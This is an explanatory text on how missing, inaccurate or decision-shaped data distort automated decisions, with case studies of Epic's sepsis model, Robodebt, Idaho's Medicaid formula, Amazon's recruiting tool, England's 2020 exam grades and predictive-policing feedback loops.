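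Much of the drop may come from a change in the label, though people often cite this as a model failing in a new place. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognized, at the time they recognized it. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* describes correspondence in which Epic objected to the different definition and to the lack of calibration to local patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, agreed that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but thought its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

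Comparing hospitals gives cleaner evidence about the setting. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once. The AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across the outside tests that *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites.

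A move can break a model in at least two ways. The mix of patients may change. A fever and a fast pulse are a useful warning in someone who was well last week, but on a cancer ward many patients have both for other reasons. Local habits may also change what a feature means. Epic's first model used antibiotics as a feature, so its scores depended partly on how readily a hospital's doctors prescribe them. (Models that read X-rays can rely on hospital-specific shortcuts in a similar way.)

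Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022. The company changed its definition of sepsis to an international consensus known as Sepsis-3, Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports. It also switched to a different type of model and let each hospital adjust it using the hospital's own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the result on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new model had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. The four systems still differed a good deal:

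| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC of the new model | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable early score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

A hospital can't safely use a threshold set at another hospital. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Even with locally set thresholds, at least 74% of the flagged patients at every site did not have sepsis.

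All four systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study can't separate the benefit of local data from the benefit of the new design. Wong and colleagues found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with each group's rate of sepsis. Sepsis-3 as they applied it counts only patients who had cultures taken and received antibiotics, so their data also leave out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations were still using the original model.

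### Filling the gaps

The most direct remedy is *targeted collection*, which means recruiting people from the groups missing from the data. This costs far less than enlarging a general sample until it includes enough of them. For the test above, a builder who recruits directly from a group that makes up 2% of the population needs 140 people instead of 7,000. But the builder has to know which groups to look for, and the easiest members to recruit, such as the patients of one city clinic, may not be typical of the rest. Because the enlarged sample no longer matches the population, the builder must also weight each group's error rate by its true share of the population when calculating the overall rate. A hospital buying a finished model can do the equivalent by testing the model on its own patients, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

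*Reweighting* takes almost no effort compared with collecting more data. The builder gives each record from a small group more weight during training, so that training no longer favors accuracy on the larger group. With 950 records from one group and 50 from another, a weight of 19 on each of the 50 makes the groups count equally. Copying records from the small group or discarding some from the large one has a similar effect.

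None of this adds information. The 50 people are still only 50, and any oddity among them now counts 19 times over. Statisticians express the loss as an *effective sample size*, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is

(950 + 50 × 19)² / (950 + 50 × 19²) = 190,

so an average over the reweighted data is about as precise as one over 190 equally weighted records. The larger group may also get worse predictions. Reweighting is worth trying when the small group has a fair number of records and the model has been neglecting them. It can't help a group with none, and it can't make a small test more precise.

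Someone who reuses a dataset often doesn't know whom it covers. Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018 that every dataset should come with a *datasheet*, a document that records when, where and how the dataset's makers gathered the data and what they recommend using it for. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked machine-learning engineers to think aloud as they worked with unfamiliar face recognition data. Some had a datasheet with seven headings: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. They noticed ethical issues earlier and more often than those without one.

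That is a good result for a remedy that takes little effort, but an engineer who notices a gap still needs the time and money to fill it. A datasheet is also limited by what its author knows. Obra and colleagues want something similar for clinical instruments, which would show doctors the participants' demographics and any known differences in performance.

The last option is to refuse to score people unlike those in the training data. Matthews recommends building systems that flag incoming data that differ substantially from the training data. A simple version checks whether each feature falls within the training data's range, and a better one measures how much a person differs from the most similar past cases. Neither will identify people whose recorded features look ordinary but relate differently to the outcome, as when the same symptoms point to different illnesses in two groups.

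A model that refuses to score some people can also miss those who need help. On Epic's advice, the hospitals using its new sepsis model disregarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, because those scores were unreliable. But between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases began within that hour and without a blood count, so those patients got no usable warning from the model. Refusing to score people protects them only if another safeguard replaces the score, such as a nurse's check or a loan officer's review. If the organization rejects people without a score or puts them at the back of the queue, the group that was missing from the data is disadvantaged again.

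### When more data harms the people it describes

Critics object that collecting more data can itself hurt disadvantaged people, who may already be watched more closely than others. Privacy is one reason for concern. Boyd notes that people have been re-identified in public datasets that their publishers had called anonymous. Members of small groups are at greater risk because few others share their combination of age, ethnicity and illness.

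In face recognition, photographs used for training can make false matches rarer, but adding photographs to the database that the system searches makes false matches more common. In a hypothetical example from NIST, doubling the number of women in the database from 20,000 to 40,000 would nearly double the false alarms for women. Someone who gives a photograph for training therefore has to trust that nobody will add it to a search database.

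More accurate software may not be in a group's interest either. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and US regulators banned it from doing so for five years, citing higher false-positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. Better training data might have spared some customers a false accusation, but they would still have been under surveillance, and by a more accurate system.

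The objection is weaker for a tool like the sepsis model, which exists to help the people it scores. Patients who stay out of the data are still scored, and a missed case can be fatal. A builder can collect less data and protect it better, for example by asking 140 volunteers to take part in a test and deleting their records afterward. If even that would put people at risk, the builder can't find out how the model treats them and shouldn't use it on them.

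## Checking that the records are correct

A dataset can include people and still contain wrong information about them. Matthews counts using inaccurate data as a separate antipattern. Such data is tempting to use because it already exists, while checking it means going back to a payslip, a medical chart or the person concerned.

The harm from an incorrect record depends on how the lender uses it. Suppose a lender's file on a customer lists a default by another person with the same name. If the customer applies for a loan, they get the wrong score, however good the model is. If the file is in the training data, the mistake slightly distorts the pattern the model applies to everyone. If the file is in the test data, a correct prediction that the customer would repay counts as an error, and the lender may choose a worse model as a result.

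### Random errors and errors that fall on one group

Suppose 20% of the borrowers in each of two groups default, and clerks enter the wrong outcome for one borrower in ten, at random. In both groups, the records will show a default rate of

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%.

More generally, a true risk of *p* will appear as 0.1 + 0.8*p*. Higher risks still appear higher, so a model trained on enough records can rank borrowers correctly, although it will overstate any true risk below 50%.

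Now suppose the clerks make these mistakes only in group B's records, perhaps because the branch that serves the group keeps poor files. The records then show a default rate of 20% in group A and 26% in group B, although the groups are identical. If the model's inputs distinguish the groups, as ZIP codes might, it will rate group B as riskier. More records from the same branch will only make the false difference look more certain. As with any biased label, a fairness test that uses the same records won't reveal the error.

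Random errors in a feature make the model rely on it less. In a simple linear model with one feature, the weight on that feature shrinks to

(variance of the true values) / (variance of the true values + variance of the errors).

If the errors in recorded income have half the variance of true incomes, the weight the model gives income falls to two thirds of what it should be. If one group's incomes are recorded less accurately than the other's, no single weight suits both, and the predictions will usually be worse for the group with poorer records. Errors therefore distort the comparison between groups unless they are about equally common in each, and even then a person can be refused a loan because of an error in their record.

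### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a program popularly known as "Robodebt" to recover what it believed were overpaid welfare benefits. The program automated a rule written by people rather than using a model that had learned from data. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) contrasts the two kinds of algorithm and traces this one to a political culture hostile to welfare recipients. Robodebt's central data mistake could just as easily spoil the inputs of a learned model.

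The tax office knew how much each employer had paid a person over a year, or over a shorter period the employer had named. The Department of Human Services knew what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefit. When the two didn't match, the department asked the person to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain it, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. It then charged a debt for each fortnight in which the average was more than a person could earn without losing benefit.

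A hypothetical person earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits, earning nothing. The employer correctly reports A$13,000 for the year, and the person truthfully declares no income while on benefits.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| True income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Income after averaging | A$500 | A$500 |
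| Error | A$500 too low | A$500 too high |

If payments fall by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150, the system concludes that the person received too much in each fortnight on benefit, by

0.5 × (A$500 − A$150) = A$175.

Over 13 fortnights, that makes a false debt of A$2,275. The department also added a 10% penalty to debts, which would bring the total to A$2,502.50.

A check of annual totals would miss the errors because they cancel out over the year. The person's benefits are still miscalculated, because errors in the fortnights they worked, when they had no benefit to adjust, can't offset errors in the other fortnights.

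Deanna Amato, who brought a test case against the government, was in much the same position. She had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student payment, and the system averaged her wages over the whole year. The rule assumed steady earnings, which few recipients had. Peter Whiteford analyzed government data for the public inquiry into the program and summarized his analysis in Austaxpolicy (2023). Among people with earnings, under 3% of those on youth payments had a stable income through the year, compared with about 5% of those on the main unemployment payment and 5% to 10% of those on parenting payments. More than 80% of those with variable incomes had fortnights in which their income differed from their average by over A$200.

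The error therefore mainly affected people with casual or seasonal work, and students, whose academic year doesn't match the tax year. Averaging would have been accurate for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight.

### Why nobody corrected the error in time

For years, the department had compared its records with the tax office's, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for more precise payment records. Robodebt treated the tax office's figure as sufficient evidence unless the person disproved it, initially for 866,857 possible overpayments.

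Many people did not receive the department's request for information, did not understand it or lacked the evidence to answer it. This weakens the government's defense that it used averaging only when people had failed to supply better information. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of recipients contacted the department. The department wrote to old addresses, and to push people online it left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters. It asked for proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some people confirmed their annual figure online because it was correct, and were not warned that the system would then average it. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 76% of the people in the online phase.

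The online system also introduced ordinary data errors. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared. When it failed to match an employer's name across two records, it could count the same wages twice. The department had launched it nationally without properly evaluating the pilot or testing the screens on users. In a case study of the program, Roger Clarke blames poor data-matching, faulty inference and a weak legal basis.

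The department had repeated warnings. Government lawyers raised doubts about averaging in 2014, before the program began. A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions later canceled some debts because an average could not prove what a person had earned in a given fortnight. The department recalculated those debts but kept using the rule that had produced them. Outside lawyers advised in a 2018 draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department responsible for welfare policy never had the advice finalized. The government stopped raising debts based on averages alone in November 2019.

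The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the program's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful, and called the program "neither fair nor legal". Some recipients probably owed money, since irregular earnings are hard to declare correctly, but the program had no reliable way to tell who they were or how much they owed.

### The cost of Robodebt

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of almost A$2,000 each. It later promised to refund this money and cancel the unpaid debts.

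A first settlement in 2021 added about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents supporting a claim that officials knew the program was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. On June 23, 2026, the court approved a new settlement that provides up to A$475 million more in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people had registered, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

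People who had repaid part of an unlawful debt can generally take a fixed A$1,750 without giving evidence of harm. Others can get A$1,000 if they show the debt caused a loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers some people who became ill after a debt contributed to the death of someone close to them. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028.

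Robodebt cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total, according to SBS News. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself.

### The Idaho care budgets

Idaho's case is closer to machine learning, because the state derived its formula from past records. Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes, pays for adults with developmental disabilities to get help at home. In Idaho, an assessor interviews each person every year and enters the results in a spreadsheet, which calculates the most the person can normally spend on services.

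After the state revised its formula, some budgets fell sharply. One man's budget dropped from $52,000 to $34,000, although the state's assessor had noted that he would lose skills and independence with fewer services. The state refused to explain the calculation and called it a trade secret. The lawyer Ritchie Eppink helped the people affected sue in 2012, and within weeks a federal court ordered the state to disclose the formula.

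Eppink (2023), in *AI in Government*, told a US Senate committee that the tool turned out to be a set of equations in hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet. A state employee had used statistical software to predict people's future spending from their assessments and past spending. Past spending is also a doubtful label for need, for the same reasons that medical cost is. Officials had written one of the two assessments and had never checked whether different assessors would give the same person the same result.

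The plaintiffs' experts found that more than two thirds of the records collected for the formula were wrong, incomplete, unbelievable or inconsistent with the agency's other systems. In an interview in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017), Eppink explained that the state had discarded two thirds of its records before calculating the formula. Discarding bad records is normal, but it is safe only if the remaining records resemble the discarded ones. Here, one of the state's most populous regions was underrepresented in the data. The state also used the formula even though its own tests had shown unexplained differences between regions.

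These details come from the plaintiffs' lawyer, but the court accepted the main ones. By his account, the court found that the formula would never produce an adequate budget for about 15% of people. When staff reviewed automated budgets, they raised more than 60% of them. People who ask for a review are more likely to have a bad budget, so the 60% isn't the formula's overall error rate, but it does suggest that many people who never asked had budgets that were too low.

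The US District Court for the District of Idaho ruled in 2016 that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated the constitutional right to due process. Its *Summary judgment decision* (2016) also recalls an earlier ruling against the state's notices, which had not explained why budgets fell and so left people unable to challenge the cuts effectively. Officials couldn't have explained the cuts anyway. Each one Eppink questioned under oath named a colleague who was supposed to understand the formula, until one named someone he had already questioned.

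After losing the case, the state agreed to build a new system by 2020, but it missed both that date and a final deadline of 2022. It chose a new assessment whose publisher wanted to keep the manual secret, and in 2023 the court held that this secrecy would also be unconstitutional. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, last updated in November 2025, reports that a court-appointed official has been trying to speed up the work since 2024 but that the state still has no fair system. In September 2025, the state was holding public sessions on how it would select another assessment, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

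The plaintiffs spent just over $40,000 on experts to analyze the formula, a little more than twice the one-year cut to that man's budget. The state could have paid for the same analysis before it used the formula on about 4,000 people.

### E-Verify

E-Verify, which US employers use to check that a new employee is legally allowed to work, compares the employee's details with government records. It is not an AI system either, but it shows what happens when another organization has to tell the person about an error. If the details don't match, the system returns a provisional refusal that the employee can contest.

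Matthews cites an estimate that, from 2006 to 2016, errors in the system caused legal workers to lose about 130,000 jobs and delayed their employment in another 580,000. Many of these errors did lasting damage because employers never gave the worker a chance to challenge or correct the information. A record not updated after a marriage or a change of citizenship can cause a mismatch, so such errors are unlikely to affect everyone equally.

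### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

Checking every label by hand is usually too expensive. *Confident learning*, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in a 2021 paper of that name, uses a model to find the labels most worth checking. For a lender with borrowers labeled "repaid" or "defaulted", it works like this:

1. Split the records into several parts. Train a model on all but one part, use it to predict the labels in the part left out, and repeat until every record has a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
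2. For each label, calculate the average probability that the model gives to that label among the records that carry it. Suppose this is 0.90 for "repaid" and 0.60 for "defaulted". These averages become the thresholds.
3. Look for records where the probability of a *different* label reaches that label's threshold. A borrower labeled "defaulted" with a 0.95 probability of repaying is suspect, and so is one labeled "repaid" with a 0.65 probability of defaulting.
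4. Count the suspect records in each direction, and scale the counts to match the number of records with each label. This gives an estimate of how often each label has replaced the other.
5. Check the suspect records by hand, correct or remove the wrong ones, and train the model again.

Separate thresholds matter because models often assign higher probabilities to one label than to another. This method doesn't flag a borrower labeled "defaulted" whose predicted probability of repaying is 0.75, even though the model predicts repayment. Some people default despite looking reliable, and deleting every such case would train the model to treat repayment as more predictable than it is.

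In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used the method to examine ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Human reviewers confirmed errors in only about half of the labels that the method flagged, so automatically deleting every flagged record would remove many good ones. Larger models reproduced the systematic label errors more than smaller ones did, so a test with wrong labels can favor the less accurate model.

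More recent audits of exams for language models have found similar or higher error rates. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2025) had people recheck 5,700 questions from a popular exam and estimated that 6.5% of the exam's questions contained an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. The research organization FutureHouse reported in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in another test, Humanity's Last Exam. The virology result is a good reason to calculate error rates separately for each part of a dataset, although none of these figures measures errors in loan or medical records.

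Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true label, which is a serious weakness for data about people. If a model has learned its assessors' prejudice against women, as in the earlier laboratory example, the unfair ratings won't look suspicious, and the method might even flag the few fair ratings as errors. It finds scattered mistakes well but can easily miss prejudice, so a builder who suspects that errors fall on one group needs evidence from outside the dataset.

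### Checking the fields and a sample of records

A builder can begin by tracing each field to its source and writing down who recorded it, why, over what period, in what unit, and any later changes. For Robodebt, the entry might have read "wages reported by employers for the financial year, divided evenly into fortnights". Anyone who compared that entry with the law, which set benefits by actual fortnightly income, could have seen the problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that departments document the assumptions and data sources behind the savings they expect from such programs. Tracing can show that a field has the wrong meaning for its intended use, but it won't find typing errors in the values.

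The builder can find errors in the records by checking a random sample from each group by hand against more reliable sources, such as payslips or medical charts. The sample has to be random because people who complain, or whose documents are easy to find, may not be typical.

Even a sample with no errors leaves some doubt about the rest of the records. If 3% of a group's records are wrong, the chance that 100 random records contain no error is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, if a check of *n* records finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 3/*n*. To be confident that the rate is below 1%, a builder therefore has to check about 300 records in each group without finding an error.

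The builder should note the direction of each error as well as the number of errors. Two groups could both have errors in 5% of their records, but the errors could make people look safer in one group and riskier in the other. Hand-checking also misses whatever the original document got wrong or left out. An accurately copied arrest report can still describe a false arrest, and an accurately copied medical chart will still lack any family history the doctor left out. A later section explains that doctors record family history less completely for Black patients.

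Missing values need a separate check because databases often store them as ordinary values. A clerk who doesn't know someone's income may enter 0 to get past a compulsory field, and a program may use 999 or January 1, 1900, as a placeholder. The model then treats these entries as real data. In a set of pneumonia records discussed in the next sections, some heart rates were coded as zero. The builder can list the most common values in each field, look for any that are impossible or suspiciously frequent, and count them by group. The builder can then mark the placeholders as missing.

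This search works well for heart rates, because no living patient has a heart rate of zero, but it can't show whether an income of zero is real or missing data. It also misses gaps that someone has filled with believable numbers. Robodebt reversed the usual mistake by replacing true zeros with an ordinary-looking A$500, so a search for strange values would not have found the errors.

### Letting people see and correct their records

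The person a record describes often knows it is wrong before anyone else does. Matthews argues that people should be able to inspect and correct input data about them, and many laws give them some right to do so. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people see the personal data an organization holds on them and have inaccuracies corrected. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers to give applicants a copy of a background report before rejecting them because of it, while lenders can generally refuse a loan and explain afterward.

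People who use these rights can uncover many errors. The US Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 people check their credit reports and announced the results in 2013. One in five had an error that a credit bureau corrected after they disputed it. About one in twenty had an error that could have led to worse terms on a loan or insurance.

The timing matters most to people who can't wait for a correction. A worker who loses a job over a mismatch may not get it back when the record is corrected, and a disabled person can't go without care during an appeal. An organization should therefore send people the data it intends to use, give them time to respond, and settle any dispute before it acts.

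People also need to see enough to recognize the mistake. Robodebt showed people their correct annual income, but the mistake was in the fortnightly figures that the system derived from it. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) gave participants the right to inspect and copy the methods, models and tools that set their budgets, and the data behind them. In a later filing, the court repeated that participants must be able to view every part of the assessment they need to challenge a cut. The Royal Commission recommended that departments using automated decisions explain them in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and publish the rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them.

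Vendors often object that publishing a formula would give away a trade secret. The Idaho court did not accept that secrecy justified cutting someone's care without explanation. Showing a person their own data and how it affected the result usually reveals much less than publishing the full formula, although an expert checking the formula itself may need more.

Asking people to correct their own records has limits even when an organization does it well. Those who have moved, are ill or struggle with official letters are the least likely to answer, so an organization that treats silence as agreement will keep their errors. It should count the replies by group and have staff check the records of people who don't respond before making a decision against them. People are also more likely to dispute an error that hurts them than one that helps them. If one group has more time or better advice,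 it will get its harmful errors corrected faster than another group, and the corrected data could show a difference between the groups that wasn't there before.

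## Learning from records of past decisions

A model can learn the wrong lesson from accurate records. If a company promoted few women, every entry in its files may be true, but a model trained on them will learn whom the company promoted rather than who deserved promotion. This is Matthews's antipattern of forgotten context. It is tempting because past decisions by experienced staff look like free expert advice on thousands of cases.

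Learning from records of past decisions goes wrong in three main ways. The label may be someone's judgment, outcomes may exist only for people whom an earlier decision approved, or each round of decisions may shape the next round of records. Fixing one of these problems often does not help with the others.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, Amazon began building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) draws on accounts from five people familiar with the project. A team in Edinburgh created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them to recognize about 50,000 terms from résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men.

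By 2015, the company had realized that the models didn't rate men and women equally for technical jobs. The models gave lower scores to résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and favored verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

A hiring model trained mostly on men's résumés doesn't always penalize women, though that imbalance is the usual explanation when one does. Suppose 800 men and 200 equally able women apply, and the company hires 20% of each. A model trained to distinguish hired from rejected applicants won't penalize the word "women's", because women were hired at the same rate as men. If the company hired only 10% of the women, the word would predict rejection and the model would penalize it. The imbalance alone does matter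 if the model scores applicants by how closely they resemble past ones, because four out of five examples are men's.

Dastin doesn't specify the label Amazon used. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman assumes that the tool looked for resemblance and says this makes it "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce.

Amazon edited the models to treat the offending terms neutrally, but Dastin's sources said this didn't rule out other discriminatory ways of sorting candidates. Deleting a word leaves the training labels unchanged, so training still favors any remaining term that helps reproduce the old pattern, and 50,000 terms are too many to check by hand.

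Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the models often recommended unqualified people, almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but didn't dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations. The case shows how a model can learn to favor men, but it doesn't establish whether Amazon rejected any woman because of the tool.

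### England's 2020 exam grades

A model can also rate people by what others did before them. In March 2020, the UK government canceled A levels, the exams that decide most university places in England. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes a statistical formula that predicted how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, using the school's past results and any change in how well its students had done in earlier exams. The teachers' ranking then determined which student got which grade.

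At a school where one student in ten usually gets a B in a subject and nobody gets an A, the formula gives a class of 20 two Bs and no As if the class resembles earlier ones. The top student gets a B, however good their work is. The school's records are correct and the prediction for the class may be accurate, but a student who deserves an A loses it because of other people's results.

Ofqual had good reason not to accept the teachers' grades unchanged. Most teachers it interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day, and the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% to 13.9%. Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so students with cautious teachers would have lost out. The formula reduced that unfairness, but it put exceptional students at schools with weak records at a disadvantage.

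The Guardian reported that the formula lowered 39.1% of about 700,000 teacher assessments in England, including 3.5% by two grades or more, and raised about 2%. Ofqual emphasized that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. In tests on 2019 results, the formula was also within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects. The last two figures count a one-grade error as a success, although a student can lose a university place over one grade.

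People disagreed about which students lost most. Carr (2020), in *A level results 2020*, reported that poorer students' grades fell more. The Department for Education's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020) replied that the formula affected students of all socio-economic backgrounds broadly equally. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) adds that the reductions were larger for better-off students at A and A*, but larger for poorer students at lower grades. Whether poorer students did worse could therefore depend on the measure. These averages don't show what happened to the strongest students at weak schools.

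The formula also gave more weight to the teachers' grades, which were usually higher, where a school had very few students in a subject. On August 17, four days after the results came out, the government abandoned the formula's reductions. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

### Outcomes missing for the people refused

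An employer that distrusts its old hiring decisions could train a model on job performance instead, and a lender could use repayment rather than its loan officers' decisions. These labels are better, but they are selective, meaning they exist only for people who received a particular decision. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that a hiring algorithm gets feedback only on people the employer hired. Scores that predict reoffending, such as COMPAS (discussed in a later section), have the same gap because the outcome is known only for people who were released.

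Adding more records of the same kind won't fill the gap, because the people missing from the records differ from the people in them, often in ways that nobody wrote down. Suppose 200 people with no credit history apply for loans. A loan officer approves 60 who bring proof of a steady job, but doesn't enter the proof in the database. Three of the 60 default, or 5%. A model trained on these records will predict a low default rate for people with no credit history and may approve all 200. If 30% of the other 140 would default, the default rate for the whole group would be 45 out of 200, or 22.5%.

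Past prejudice can also make the group it harmed look unusually safe in the records. If officers demanded stronger evidence from one group, the few members they approved will probably repay more often than other borrowers. A builder might fill in the missing outcomes by counting everyone the lender refused as a defaulter, but the label would then reflect the officers' past judgments again, including their prejudice.

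### Estimating the missing outcomes

Suppose a strict loan officer sees 1,000 applicants and approves 600, of whom 60 default. The lender wants to know how many of the 1,000 would have defaulted if everyone had been approved. It can start with *bounds*, the lowest and highest answers that fit the records. If none of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, the rate is 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. If all of them would have, it is 46%. This range is too wide to help much in setting a lending policy, but it shows how little the lender can conclude from the records alone. If the lender assumes that the people it refused were at least as risky as those it approved, the lower bound rises to 10%.

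Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers can narrow the range. Suppose a lenient officer at the same branch also sees 1,000 applicants and approves 900, of whom 135 default. If the branch assigns applicants to officers at random, the two sets of applicants should be alike. The lenient officer's 300 extra approvals therefore account for the 75 extra defaults, a default rate of 25%. Only 100 of this officer's applicants have unknown outcomes, so the overall default rate must be between 13.5% and 23.5%, apart from chance differences.

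The 25% figure also depends on the lenient officer approving everyone the strict one would have approved. If the officers look for different things, the figure mixes several kinds of applicant. The comparison suits bail decisions well because many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so no experiment is needed.

The lenient officer's records can also test a model. From those 900 borrowers, the builder removes the 300 that the model rates riskiest and counts the defaults among the other 600, whose outcomes the lender already knows. If clearly fewer than 60 defaulted, the model does better than the strict officer while approving the same number of people.

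Approving some refused applicants at random gives the most direct evidence of how many would default. Suppose the lender picks 40 of the strict officer's 400 refusals by lottery, approves them, and finds that 12 default. That suggests a default rate of 30% among refused applicants, and so about 18% among all applicants. With only 40 people, the 30% could be off by about 14 percentage points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 320 people. In training, each of the 40 should count ten times, because each represents ten refused applicants.

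Of these methods, only a lottery reveals anything about people every officer would refuse. It costs the lender money and can leave borrowers with debts they can't repay, so small loans are a sensible way to start. A lottery is much harder to justify for bail, since releasing people judges consider dangerous could put others at risk.

### How patrols confirm their own forecasts

Models trained on records can also be wrong because the records depend on where people looked. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police have always sent 60 of their 100 patrols to district A and 40 to district B. If each patrol records one offense a week, the records show 60 offenses in A and 40 in B. A model trained on them will estimate that A has 60% of the crime and recommend sending 60% of the patrols there.

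The records for the next week and every later week will match the forecast. They reflect only how the police split their patrols, even though they seem to prove the model right. If the police instead send everyone to the district with more recorded crime, district B will disappear from the records.

Matthews observes that a system for predicting earthquakes was reused for policing, although an earthquake forecast doesn't affect where the next earthquake happens. PredPol, one of the first companies to sell such software in the United States, divides a city into small squares and forecasts the rate of crime in each. Its published formula for square *n* at time *t* is

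λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where μₙ is the square's constant background rate and the sum covers its past recorded crimes, at times *tᵢ*. The number θ sets how much each crime raises the forecast, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. A recorded crime raises the forecast by the same amount whether crime has increased or a patrol happened to be nearby.

### The urn model

Ensign and colleagues use a simple model to show how such a loop develops. An urn contains red balls for district A and black balls for district B, and the mix represents what the police believe about where crime happens. Each day, the police draw a ball, put it back, and send an officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of that color.

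When the two districts have equal crime, the police never learn this, because the long-run share of red balls is random and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each color the urn held at the start. If the urn began with 60 red and 40 black balls, the long-run share of red averages 60% and falls between about 50% and 70% in 95% of cases.

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. A fair split would send about 48% of patrols to A. But if A's current share is *x*, its expected share of newly added balls is

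10*x* / (10*x* + 11(1 − *x*)),

which is less than *x* as long as both colors are in the urn. A's share therefore keeps falling, and in the long run every patrol goes to B.

This can take a very long time. If there are 100 balls of each color at the start, the number of black balls would have to grow roughly 2,000-fold before A's share fell to a third. With rates this close, a real police force would see a slow drift. The loop works faster when the rates differ more or old records gradually drop out. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days with fading records, using estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. One area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there.

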